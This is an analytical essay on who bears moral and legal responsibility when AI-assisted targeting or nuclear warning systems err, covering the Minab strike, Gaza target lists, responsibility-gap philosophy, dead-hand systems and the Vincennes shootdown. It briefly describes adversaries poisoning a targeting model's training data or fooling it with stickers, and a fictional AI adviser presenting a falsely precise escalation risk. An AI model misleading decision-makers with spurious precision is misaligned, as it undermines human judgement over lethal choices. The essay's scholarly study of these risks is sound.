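The table compares the two campaigns with two kinds of nuclear targeting. The last two rows are inference from public descriptions.

| Case | Time available to check | How an entry becomes wrong | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | Years for the entry, days for the final list | A base becomes a school | Anyone with an online map |
| Gaza, as the officers described it | About 20 seconds for each person | An innocent person's data resemble a militant's | An analyst who looks further |
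| Prepared nuclear plan | Months or years | A site closes or changes its use | A few people with clearance |
| Crisis search for mobile launchers | Minutes | A truck resembles a launcher, or the launcher drives away | The officer watching the sensor |

Nuclear planners usually have far longer to review a fixed target than Central Command had in February 2026. The extra time protects against haste only if somebody uses it, and the wrong entry for the school went uncorrected for years in peacetime. Nuclear plans have also contained targeting that few people would have defended. Fred Kaplan's history *The Bomb* (2020) describes how civilian officials who gained access to the American plan in the late 1980s found hundreds of warheads aimed at Moscow.

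Secrecy makes a database harder to maintain. The analyst who noticed the school recorded it in the wrong system, and the strict separation of information in nuclear work gives a correction more chances to get lost. An outsider could have told the Pentagon that the building in Minab was a school, but outsiders cannot correct a secret list of nuclear targets. AI could help by comparing every entry with recent images and reporting those that no longer match. Somebody would still have to be responsible for acting on the reports, or they would go unused, as the analyst's note did.

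Sites with both nuclear and conventional uses create another problem, because a database entry can be true and still mislead. China's DF-26 missile, for instance, can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. An analyst may correctly identify its launcher and enter it as part of a conventional missile unit, but never record that the unit also has nuclear weapons. In a campaign that hits 1,000 targets on the first day, staff could then approve a strike on nuclear forces without anyone having decided to attack them. An inquiry would need to find out who gave the site only one label and whether the software allowed a second.

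Estimates of civilian harm transfer less directly to nuclear targeting. In Minab, a correct entry would have taken the school off the list, but a nuclear weapon can destroy a school even when every entry is right. A 100-kiloton airburst would wreck most houses within about three kilometres. The planner's estimate therefore depends on the target, the weapon, the height of the burst and the people nearby. Planners can also leave an effect out of their estimates for so long that nobody remembers deciding to. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the political scientist Lynn Eden showed that American planners calculated blast damage for decades but ignored fire, which would often have destroyed a larger area.

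Software can make estimates with such omissions look more precise than they are. Abraham's sources said the Israeli army estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of residents thought to have left the neighbourhood. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house with ten residents was recorded as having five, even if all ten were still inside. The Israeli military says it assesses the expected harm separately for each target. A nuclear planner would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because people might flee cities in a crisis and the figures in the plan would quickly go out of date.

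### Looking for a launcher in a crisis

The closest nuclear parallel to these campaigns is a search for mobile missiles during a crisis, when staff might have to add new locations to a plan within minutes. Checking a sighting gives the launcher time to move, which was not a problem in Minab. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher can be up to 3.3 kilometres away after five minutes, anywhere within an area of about 35 square kilometres. After fifteen minutes, the distance grows to 10 kilometres and the area to about 314 square kilometres. A launcher that keeps to the roads has fewer places to go, but staff are still under pressure to approve the first sighting.

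Continuous tracking would relieve some of this pressure, because staff could examine the object while a sensor followed it. They would then depend on the software not to confuse the launcher with another truck when both passed under a bridge.

With an error rate of one in ten and independent errors, a list of ten supposed launchers would have only about a 35% chance of being entirely correct (0.9 to the tenth power). Each mistake could cause a nuclear explosion where there was no launcher and leave a real one free to fire. Even a government that cared mainly about destroying every missile would have reason to demand careful checks, but it might instead ask for more weapons to cover the doubtful locations, and kill more people as a result.

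Any rule about how old a sighting may be, or how many people must confirm it, would have to exist before the search began. Central Command's staff had no shared understanding of whether Maven would detect outdated information. A nuclear command could avoid this confusion by noting, for each item in a proposed target's record, when someone last verified it and which officer must reject it if it is too old.

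## Which ethical frameworks assign responsibility, and do they leave a gap?

If a rule requires a particular officer to reject outdated sightings and that officer approves one, it is easy to say who failed. It is harder to assign responsibility when everyone followed sensible rules and the system still made a deadly mistake. Some philosophers think nobody deserves blame in such a case. Their critics think somebody does but disagree about whom.

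Oimann's survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (2023), separates easy cases from hard ones. In an easy case, someone used the weapon to commit a crime, such as by programming it to attack civilians. In a hard case, the weapon caused harm although no human intended it or acted carelessly. The false-warning case could be either, but suppose it is a hard one. The developer disclosed the model's error rates, and the tester used the best tests available. The commander read the results and had good reason to think the new system safer than the old one. The officer checked as much as time allowed. The model then misread a kind of event that nobody had thought of, and the leader launched.

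### The argument for a gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term in 2004, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. Their reasoning comes down to three premises:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing.
2. When a learning system does something unforeseeable, the people who built, approved and used it lacked that control and knowledge.
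3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.

It follows that nobody deserves blame, even though the deaths seem to call for it.

Matthias explains the first premise using the example of an operating manual. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to the operator by describing in the manual what the machine will do. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes. The manufacturer of a learning machine cannot describe how it will respond to every situation, especially if it keeps learning after it is sold.

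One of Matthias's examples resembles nuclear warning. The designers of software that looks for lung cancer in microscope images accepted more false positives so that it would rarely miss a cancer. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false positive if users knew the machine's limits, because the programmer had chosen the less dangerous kind of error. The developer of a missile-warning model may not have this defence, because a false positive may well be the more dangerous error for a state whose submarines could retaliate after an attack.

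Matthias also assumed that society could not give up learning machines, because simpler ones cannot handle tasks such as traffic control. That assumption is less convincing for nuclear warning, which worked for decades with older software. A government that installs a learned model there has chosen to do so and can be asked to explain its choice.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He excuses the designers because a system that learns may do things they neither predicted nor encouraged. He excuses the commander if the aircraft really chose its own target. He also rejects blaming the aircraft, because blame implies the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer in the way punishment requires. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but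 understand too little to deserve punishment. Because Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

He thinks human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but that the problem returns when the human relies on a machine's interpretation. His example is a fighter pilot whose display labels other aircraft as friend or foe. The officer in the false-warning case is in much the same position.

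Sparrow's argument is weaker for a warning model than for his aircraft. He concedes that if a weapon's autonomy meant only that it was unpredictable, its commander might be as responsible as an artillery officer, who accepts that some shells will land off target. His case for excusing the commander requires a machine with something like aims of its own, and a warning model has none because it only sorts sensor data. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply to Sparrow and others, argues that even fully autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. A critic can also object that if the machine really decides, it begins to look like something we could blame, and if it doesn't, people made the decision. Sparrow's best answer is the child soldier, who really decides but isn't fully to blame.

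The point about knowledge still holds despite these objections. An artillery officer can look up how far shells tend to stray, but nobody has a table showing how far a model is likely to err on an event missing from both its training data and its tests.

### Blame for taking the risk

Himmelreich (2019) rejects the second premise. He argues that commanders do have control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. In the false-warning case, the commander who approved the system could be responsible, since they could have left it switched off, raised the alarm threshold or required separate confirmation.

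The commander may be responsible for the model's error despite not knowing which event would cause it. Someone who fires a rifle into a dark forest is to blame if the bullet kills a walker, even without knowing whether it would hit anyone. A commander who accepts a threshold that produces one false alarm a year at least knows that false alarms will happen.

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) looks for the responsible person at the beginning of the process. He imagines a car factory that runs without people, except that somebody must press a button to start each cycle. One day a part is missing, and instead of stopping, the robots redesign the car around it. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, because they only executed a program that let them adapt. But he admits that holding the person who pressed the button responsible for the whole outcome may be too much.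 In a warning centre, that person might be a technician who switches on the system at the start of a shift and had no say in buying it. The argument shows that a human is causally responsible for starting the process, but it is a poor way to find the person who deserves blame.

The hardest case for all these views is a risk that was worth taking. In an invented example, a commander replaces a warning system that has a 2% chance of causing a mistaken launch over ten years with an AI system that has a 1% chance. If the AI system causes a mistaken launch anyway, the commander knowingly took a risk that killed millions of people, but keeping the old system would have been riskier. The leader, unlike the commander, could have given up launch on warning, and so has more to answer for.

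Unlike patients who accept the justified risks of surgery, the people the missiles killed did not consent to the risk, and most of them lived in a country that had no vote on it. This is a reason to demand a much lower risk, but it doesn't make the commander's choice between the two systems wrong.

Calderonio lists the philosopher Peter Königs among those who reject the gap, but Königs's 2022 article on responsibility gaps is more cautious. He asks believers in the gap to say exactly when one occurs and why it would be bad. If the commander chose correctly, perhaps nobody deserves blame and our ideas about blame need no repair. Matthias himself observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. That is tolerable for a lost Mars rover, but no insurer could compensate the survivors of a nuclear strike. Königs's challenge is therefore easier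 to accept for most machines than for AI used in nuclear threat detection or target selection.

### Responsibility that comes with command

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter from an American defence studies centre, Filler argues that responsibility follows authority, so a commander who delegates a task to a sailor or a machine stays responsible for the result. Filler's example is that a navy removes a captain whose ship collides with another through negligence, even if the captain was asleep at the time. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also relies on the chain of command, which he thinks distributes responsibility among a weapon's creators and their civilian and military superiors.

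The captain's case doesn't settle the question of blame. Captains can lose command because of the role they hold, and a navy can have good reasons to remove someone who did nothing shameful. Filler says the navy doesn't punish leaders for every failure, but removes those who fail to build crews that act responsibly without constant supervision. That failure is a kind of fault, and the commander in the hard version of the false-warning case did not commit it. Whether a court could convict the commander is a separate question that depends on legal rules about what superiors must know and prevent.

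Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. In the false-warning case, the head of the nuclear command might have signed such a pledge when the system entered service.

Under the proposal, a general who has to sign is more likely to read the test results. The public would also have a person to question, though not necessarily one who deserves blame. But resignation or prison, which may be a serious penalty for wrongly destroying one building, would be almost meaningless after the destruction of several cities.

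### Blaming the state

In the false-warning case, some of the relevant decisions and knowledge belonged to the state rather than to any one person. In a 2021 argument about autonomous weapons, Isaac Taylor claimed that group responsibility can fill the gaps that individual responsibility leaves. Philosophers call an organisation a *group agent* if it has procedures for forming judgements and acting on them, so its decisions are more than the sum of what its members want. A defence ministry that reviews evidence, adopts a policy and later corrects it fits this description fairly well. It may also know far more than any one of its officials.

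The political scientist Neta Crawford, as Devitt explains, draws a related distinction between civilian deaths in war that are genuine accidents and those that follow systematically from an organisation's rules, training and choice of weapons. She thinks militaries wrongly treat many of the systematic deaths as accidents, and that military organisations should themselves count as moral agents. By this standard, the deaths in the false-warning case would be systematic if the state had adopted launch on warning knowing that its sensors raised false alarms.

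Critics of holding organisations responsible object that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. Sparrow similarly argued that a machine cannot be held responsible because it cannot suffer. Anyone who holds that a state can be blameworthy without suffering has to explain why a sufficiently advanced machine could not be blameworthy too. One possible answer is that a state consists of people who can feel ashamed of what it did, apologise for it and change its policy. But punishing a state usually means punishing its citizens. Citizens who had opposed the warning system would pay reparations alongside those who built it, and people born after the launch might have to pay too.

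Blaming the state can also be a way to avoid blaming anyone in it. Ministers may find it easier to say that the country made a terrible mistake than to say which of them ignored the test results. Group responsibility is most persuasive when an inquiry has looked for individual fault and found that it doesn't fully explain what happened.

### The gap as an institutional choice

Filler argues that any accountability gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not from AI itself. Commanders should know what data trained a system, where it fails and how its performance may drift. If they cannot explain when it is reliable, they should not delegate lethal action to it. In the false-warning case, Filler would ask who approved a model for conditions in which nobody understood its behaviour.

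He also writes that when an AI system predicts an imminent attack with high confidence, leaders may feel that technology compels them to strike, although they are still choosing to do so. A fictional scene in *AI In The Line Of Fire* shows how this might look. An AI adviser called Prometheus recommends an underwater nuclear explosion as a warning to an opponent, and puts the risk of escalation at 14.2%. The decimal makes the estimate sound like a measurement. Even if the estimate was right, a president who accepted the advice would be choosing to run a risk of escalation of about one in seven.

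Filler's position usefully corrects the idea that complexity excuses everybody, but it may be true only by definition. If every unforeseen failure proves that the commander did not understand the system well enough, no failure could be blameless, however careful people were. Filler also says that a commander who refuses AI that could have saved lives may have "dirty hands", a moral burden that remains even after a justified decision. The commander in the false-warning case could then carry a burden whichever system they chose. Filler can reply that a burden is not the same as blame, but a careful commander who bears a burden without deserving blame is close to the case Matthias described.

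Matthias's own view has since become somewhat more political. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, he said that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, along with rich people who can afford to ignore rules. This is closer to Filler's diagnosis than to Matthias's 2004 argument, which was about losing control of machines.

### Which gap is in dispute?

Some of these writers disagree less than they appear to, because they mean different things by responsibility. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates four problems. The *culpability gap* is the responsibility gap that Matthias described. A *moral accountability gap* exists when people cannot explain their own actions to one another, for instance because they relied on an opaque model. A *public accountability gap* exists when citizens cannot get an explanation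 from public bodies. An *active responsibility gap* exists when the people who design or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm.

| Gap | What is missing in the false-warning case | Where the theories disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the launch | Matthias and Sparrow find nobody; Himmelreich points to commanders, and Taylor adds groups |
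| Moral accountability | An officer who can explain why the warning seemed real | Filler says commanders must be able to explain when a system is reliable; Matthias doubts that anyone can inspect what a neural network has learned |
| Public accountability | A government that explains the system to outsiders | Champagne and Tonkens would supply a person to question, who might still be blameless |
| Active responsibility | People who look for the danger and can stop it | Filler demands this before deployment; Matthias's argument leaves room for it |

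Filler and Matthias can both be right, because institutions may have been able to prevent the active responsibility gap and there may still be a rare failure for which nobody deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that bureaucracies could produce such gaps long before machine learning, and they warn against expecting a single tool to close all four gaps. A perfect recording of the model's calculations might help an officer explain the warning, but it would not give the public access to the recording or make a careful commander guilty.

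Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He treats moral responsibility as a flexible set of practices that people can extend to new technologies. On this view, they can respond to the false warning by demanding reasons from the officials and by correcting or withdrawing the model. That response is sensible, but people also correct or withdraw faulty brakes without holding the brakes responsible. Tigard's account does more for moral accountability than for culpability, and relatives of the dead might reasonably object that retraining a model does not tell them who is to blame.

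John Danaher argued in 2016 that people who suffer a serious wrong tend to look for someone to punish. If a robot caused the harm and no human deserves punishment, there is a mismatch that he calls the *retribution gap*. People still want to punish someone, and they may choose a scapegoat. In the country that launched the missiles, that could easily be the officer who forwarded the warning. In the country that was hit, survivors may want to punish the whole nation responsible for the launch, and their government may still have missiles of its own. A retaliatory strike would then kill millions of people who had no part in the error. Of all these theories, Danaher's best explains why having nobody to blame could be dangerous, even if it isn't unjust.

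### When nobody is left to ask

Most of this debate assumes that society survives the accident. A large nuclear exchange might leave nobody to hold an inquiry, which would affect the four gaps differently. A commander who knowingly approved a dangerous system would still deserve blame, but public accountability would be impossible.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about culpability gaps partly because people who can always avoid blame have less reason to be careful, and because victims may go without compensation. After a nuclear war, both problems could arise even if an official was plainly guilty. The threat of a trial will do little to deter an official who expects the war to destroy the courts. The gap in active responsibility therefore matters most, because it is the only one that people can close in time to prevent the war.

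Judging people before any harm occurs also removes an element of luck. Suppose commanders in two countries install the same badly tested warning model. In one country, a rare reflection triggers a false alarm and a war, but in the other the reflection never occurs. Both commanders made the same decision, yet if blame depends on harm, only the first would face it. Philosophers call this problem *moral luck*. No false alarm has yet led to a nuclear launch, so every official who has approved a warning system has been lucky in this sense, and none will have to explain the risk they accepted if accountability begins only after a disaster.

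A judgement made in advance rests on estimates. Nobody can show that a warning system has a 1% chance of causing a war as firmly as an inquiry can show that a particular chip failed. An official may be blamed for a risk that turns out to be imaginary, or cleared because the estimate left something out. It is fairer to ask what the official did to investigate the risk, which evidence they rejected and who had the power to overrule them.

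### Kavka's paradoxes

A state that relies on deterrence makes its most serious decision before any attack, when it threatens to retaliate. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka considered a leader who can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many innocent people and do no good.

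In an invented example, a state that makes no threat has a 10% chance of suffering an attack that would kill 50 million of its people. If it sincerely intends to retaliate, the chance falls to 1%, but an attack would then cause 100 million deaths on the two sides together. The expected number of deaths falls from 5 million (0.10 × 50 million) to 1 million (0.01 × 100 million). Kavka drew three paradoxical conclusions from cases like this:

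- It can be right to intend to do something that it would be wrong to do.
- A rational and morally good person cannot form this intention, because such a person knows there would be no good reason to carry it out.
- It may therefore be right for a good leader to become a worse person, one who really would retaliate.

Many people believe it is always wrong to intend to do wrong. Kavka made an exception for an intention formed only to prevent the situation in which the person would act on it.

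A leader who sets up a machine to retaliate automatically would still be responsible for the killing, even though he would never have to form the intention to kill at the moment of attack and so seems to avoid the second and third paradoxes. We blame a drunk driver for a crash even if he was too drunk to control the car, because he was sober when he started drinking. Philosophers call this *tracing*, because it traces responsibility back to an earlier choice. The leader's earlier choice is to set up the machine, which he does sober and with years to think about it. If a real attack sets off the machine, the attacker shares the blame because he ignored the threat.

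After a false alarm there is no attacker to share responsibility, and Kavka's exception no longer helps. The threat was supposed to make retaliation unnecessary by preventing an attack, but it cannot prevent a false alarm caused by sunlight reflecting off a cloud. Suppose that a mistaken launch in the example would also lead to 100 million deaths. Each percentage point of risk of a mistaken launch then adds 1 million expected deaths. Since the threat prevents 4 million expected deaths, a 4% risk would cancel its benefit. A leader who defends the threat with this sort of calculation therefore has to find out how likely a mistaken launch is, and has little excuse for not trying.

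### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with Perimeter, a system often called the "dead hand" that entered service in 1985. David Hoffman described it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Soviet leaders could activate it in a crisis. If it then lost contact with them and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. The Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version but decided to keep the crew.

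Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, thought it made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who doubted a warning could activate the system and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This is a serious argument because Perimeter needed evidence of explosions, not only of approaching missiles, so the reflections that caused the satellite false alarm in 1983 could not have triggered it by themselves.

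Responsibility for a launch by Perimeter would begin with the leader who activated it. The crew would also have a choice, but they might know only that their superiors were silent and that the sensors had registered explosions, and they could hardly assess whether retaliation would achieve anything. They would be acting almost as part of the mechanism, so it would be harsh to blame them as much as the leader who put them in that position.

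In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American equivalent of Perimeter in War on the Rocks. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles might leave the President too little time to respond. The United States might therefore need an AI-based system, with responses decided in advance, that could detect an attack, decide on the response and direct the nuclear forces. Unlike Perimeter, this system was meant to act within the short warning time, when a false alarm is still possible.

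Shanahan, who then headed the Pentagon's AI centre, publicly rejected the idea that year, although he strongly supported other military uses of AI. Luke O'Brien also opposed it in a reply for War on the Rocks. A state with missile submarines at sea can already retaliate after losing its capital, so it has to show why a machine that acts sooner would be worth the added risk of a mistake.

The political scientist Nathan Orlando returned to the debate in 2026 in the journal Survival. According to a summary by RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, he grants that a dead hand has the great advantage of making retaliation certain even if part of the command system failed. He also accepts that the time to decide could shrink to three minutes. But he argues that human doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable, and that AI should not make launch decisions. Petrov is one of his main examples.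 Orlando thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had confirmed the warning, but no one can be that sure.

Orlando also doubts that any ban on automated launch decisions could be reliably enforced. He argues that a potential attacker is less likely to attack if it suspects that retaliation would be automatic. If suspicion is enough, a state could deter attacks without building an automated launch system. Its leaders would then be responsible for the bluff, which is itself dangerous, and it remains unclear how a rival might react to it.

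The President would still be responsible under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, since the President would presumably choose the responses beforehand. The President would have far more time to decide than the leader in the false-warning case, and so less excuse for a bad choice, but would lack information available only on the day of the alarm. During the Moon alarm of 1960, one reason for doubt was reportedly Khrushchev's visit to New York. A machine could have used that fact only if someone had programmed it, perhaps years earlier, to check the Soviet leader's whereabouts.

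### If deterrence itself is wrong

Some critics think the wrong begins before any weapon is used. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987) that deterrence depends on a conditional intention to kill innocent people. They thought this intention wrong even if nobody acts on it, so they rejected Kavka's exception. In Hiroshima in 2019, Pope Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as their use.

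The theologian Paul Ramsey, who defended some forms of deterrence, used a story about road safety to illustrate the objection to threatening civilians. In it, drivers stop having accidents one holiday weekend because someone has tied a baby to the front bumper of every car. The babies might all survive and the tactic might save many lives, but it would still be a monstrous way to regulate traffic.

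Sparrow thinks weapons of mass destruction are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for who in particular dies. If so, nuclear weapons already fail the test he applies to autonomous weapons, whether or not AI supplies the warning. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow's later work, argues that autonomous weapons do not differ morally from widely accepted weapons in the way he claims. An opponent of deterrence could agree that AI adds no new kind of wrong and still condemn the whole system.

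On this view, a better division of blame cannot justify nuclear deterrence. A gang that records exactly who guards its hostage makes its members easier to hold to account, but gains no right to keep the hostage. Defenders of deterrence reply that disarming alone might make an attack more likely, and that a leader who refused to make the threat would bear some responsibility for any resulting deaths. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), accepted deterrence as a response to extreme danger, but held that the threat itself was immoral and that states had a duty to look for a way out of it.

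People who reject nuclear deterrence can still want careful officers and well-tested models while the missiles exist, because a mistaken launch would kill the same people whether or not deterrence is moral. They may also fear that clear lines of responsibility will make nuclear weapons look more respectable and help governments keep them. A government could answer that fear only by treating better oversight as a reason to reduce the danger further, not as permission to keep missiles ready to launch.

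## Who answers in law for a mistaken attack?

Lawyers would split the false-warning case into separate claims. A claim against the state that launched can succeed even if no individual is found guilty. To convict an individual, prosecutors would have to prove what that person knew and intended. Survivors could also sue the company that built the model, but American law strongly protects military suppliers.

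### A software fault does not excuse the state

The *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), completed by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out when a state has broken international law and what it then owes. They are not a treaty, but lawyers generally accept them as a statement of binding custom. A state is responsible if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as an act of the state. Armed forces are a state organ, so a mistaken launch is an act of the state, whichever officer or program contributed to it.

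Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, apply this rule to autonomous cyber weapons. They think writers too often turn to Article 8, which covers people outside the government who act under its control. The test for such control is very demanding. In a 1986 case about Nicaraguan rebels, the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that the United States did not control the rebels closely enough, even though it financed them, equipped them and selected their targets. That test does not apply to a system that the armed forces themselves operate. Article 7 also makes a state responsible for soldiers who disobey orders, so it would be odd to excuse the state when its software malfunctions. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) likewise treats states as responsible for wrongful acts that involve AI.

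The articles excuse a state in a few circumstances. The one closest to a software fault is *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. The false warning did not make it impossible to comply, because the leader could have waited. A state also loses this excuse if it accepted the risk, which it arguably does by installing a model with a known false-alarm rate.

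The state would have a better argument if an enemy had caused the error. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, mentions that an enemy could corrupt a model's training data, jam the model, or put stickers on a civilian object so that the model mistakes it for a military one. The argument would probably fail if proper tests would have exposed the tampering. It would be stronger if an intruder altered a well-protected model after the tests, although a human leader would still have given the order to launch.

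A leader's order to launch on a false warning would breach Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits force against other states, unless an exception applies. According to Buchan, most commentators think a state must have intended to use force against the victim, but he concludes from state practice that intention is unnecessary. The disagreement matters most for a weapon that fires by itself. When a leader orders the launch, the state intends to use force, so it would meet the intention requirement even if most commentators are right.

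### Can a state defend itself by mistake?

The Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and in this case none occurred. Lawyers call it *putative* self-defence when a state uses force in good faith against an attack that is not happening. Amoroso and colleagues observe that the debate has mostly concerned cyberattacks, and they find the question more troubling for nuclear warning because the consequences could be catastrophic.

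On the strict view, an honest mistake is no excuse. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)* explains that attribution and breach are objective matters, and that the International Law Commission's list of excuses does not include mistake. A state that retaliates against the wrong government after a cyberattack therefore acts at its own risk. The International Court of Justice was similarly strict in its 2003 ruling on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, holding that whether force was necessary for self-defence is an objective question that leaves the state no discretion. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) suggests liability without fault for states that use force because of a mistake of fact.

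The legal scholar Marko Milanovic tentatively suggested in 2020 that the law might excuse a mistake if it was honest and objectively reasonable and the state was reacting on the spot. He took the last condition from the American statesman Daniel Webster, who wrote after a British raid in 1837 that the need for self-defence must be overwhelming and leave no time to deliberate.

Launch on warning seems to fit this description, since the leader has only minutes to decide. But much of the hurry comes from the state's own policy, at least if its submarines could retaliate later. The state's belief that it is under attack must also be reasonable. If the confidence score greatly overstates the chance of an attack, the leader may honestly believe the warning, but a state that never checked what the score meant would struggle to show that the belief was reasonable. It would probably have to show how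 it trained and tested the model, whether it had tried to fool the model, and whether an independent sensor agreed. Since most of this evidence is secret, a state might be unable to prove its defence without revealing how its warning system works.

A state with a valid excuse might still owe compensation, because Article 27 of the Commission's articles leaves that possibility open. The excuse would cover only the decision to use force. The law of armed conflict governs the choice of weapons and targets. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets and forbids attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm.

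### What the Court left undecided in 1996

At the UN General Assembly's request, the International Court of Justice gave an opinion in July 1996 on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges agreed unanimously that any use must comply with the Charter and the law of armed conflict. The Court then held that use would "generally" violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not conclude definitively whether use would be lawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the President's casting vote decided it. Three of the seven dissenters thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in all circumstances.

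The Court never held that using nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence would be lawful, although Amoroso and colleagues describe it as the only exception to the general rule. The Court's opinion is advisory, binds no state and does not address mistakes. In the false-warning case, the state's survival was never at stake, although its leader thought it was. If the leader's belief were enough, a false alarm could move a launch from the generally unlawful category into the one that the Court left open. A government could then have more legal freedom because its sensors were worse, which would be a strange result.

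### Iran Air Flight 655

In the best-documented modern case of mistaken self-defence, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. A sailor on the Vincennes queried the airliner's transponder and reported a military code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship's recordings later showed that the airliner had sent only a civilian code. The sailor had probably left his equipment set to the distance of the airport, which the Iranian military also used, and picked up the code of an aircraft on the ground there. The Vincennes sent several radio warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after first learning of the aircraft as a possible threat.

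The American inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that stress had probably led some of the crew to unknowingly distort correct data from Aegis. It judged Rogers's decision reasonable given the information he had, and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly near a battle. A letter of censure was recommended for one officer, but Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci rejected it, so nobody was punished. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his service as the ship's captain.

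The finding may be fair to Rogers, but it is a poor substitute for a judgement on the United States. The American military was investigating itself, and its published report did not disclose that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian territorial waters. Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior military officer at the time of the attack, acknowledged in 1992 that the ship had been there.

The United States told the UN Security Council that it had acted in self-defence. Several other governments, including those of Britain, France and Japan, seemed to accept that a mistake about an attack might excuse a state. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the United States disputed the Court's jurisdiction. They settled in February 1996, before the Court had ruled on anything, so it never decided whether a reasonable mistake excuses a state. The United States agreed to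 pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. It paid *ex gratia*, meaning voluntarily and without admitting liability.

### Why a mistake is rarely a war crime

The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to act as they did, and must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have read this knowledge requirement as close to certainty, so awareness of a risk is not enough.

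Under Article 32, a mistake of fact, even a careless one, excuses someone if it means that they lacked the required intent or knowledge. A comment on Opinio Juris' *MH17 Should Be Framed as Murder, Not as a War Crime* (2014) explains that the mistake has to be reasonable only when negligence is enough for the crime. If Rogers thought he was shooting at a fighter, he did not intend to attack civilians, however badly his crew had read the data.

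A state can break the law without anyone committing a war crime. In January 2020, Iranian air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. Just Security's *Iran Plane Downing* (2020) concluded that if the shooting was a mistake, Iran most likely violated the law of armed conflict, but nobody committed a war crime.

In the false-warning case, the officer believed the warning and passed it on, while the developer and the tester never intended an attack. The leader is easier to prosecute, because someone who orders a nuclear strike on a city knows that it will kill civilians, even if the warning is false. If the targets were missile silos, prosecutors would have to prove the leader knew that civilian deaths would be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A leader who thinks those silos are firing will expect a large advantage from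 destroying them, so the false warning would help the defence.

Knowing a system's error rate can amount to knowing that mistakes will happen, if the system makes enough decisions. Amoroso and colleagues argue that Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it had no right to attack when it accepted errors in about 10% of the entries on its target lists in Gaza, and that individuals might be criminally liable. If errors are independent, a list of 100 people with that error rate has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of containing no mistakes (0.9^100). A commander who approves a warning system with a 1% chance of causing a mistaken launch over ten years might put many more people at risk, but does not know that a mistaken launch will happen and expects it not to. Article 30 is therefore poorly suited to a small chance of an enormous disaster.

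The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects to treating this as a problem specific to machines, because people who make honest targeting mistakes also escape conviction. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) is a reply to him. His comparison fits the Vincennes case, in which people misread accurate data and nobody stood trial. AI may still make convictions rarer, since the people who knew about a model's weaknesses may have left the project years before anyone relied on it.

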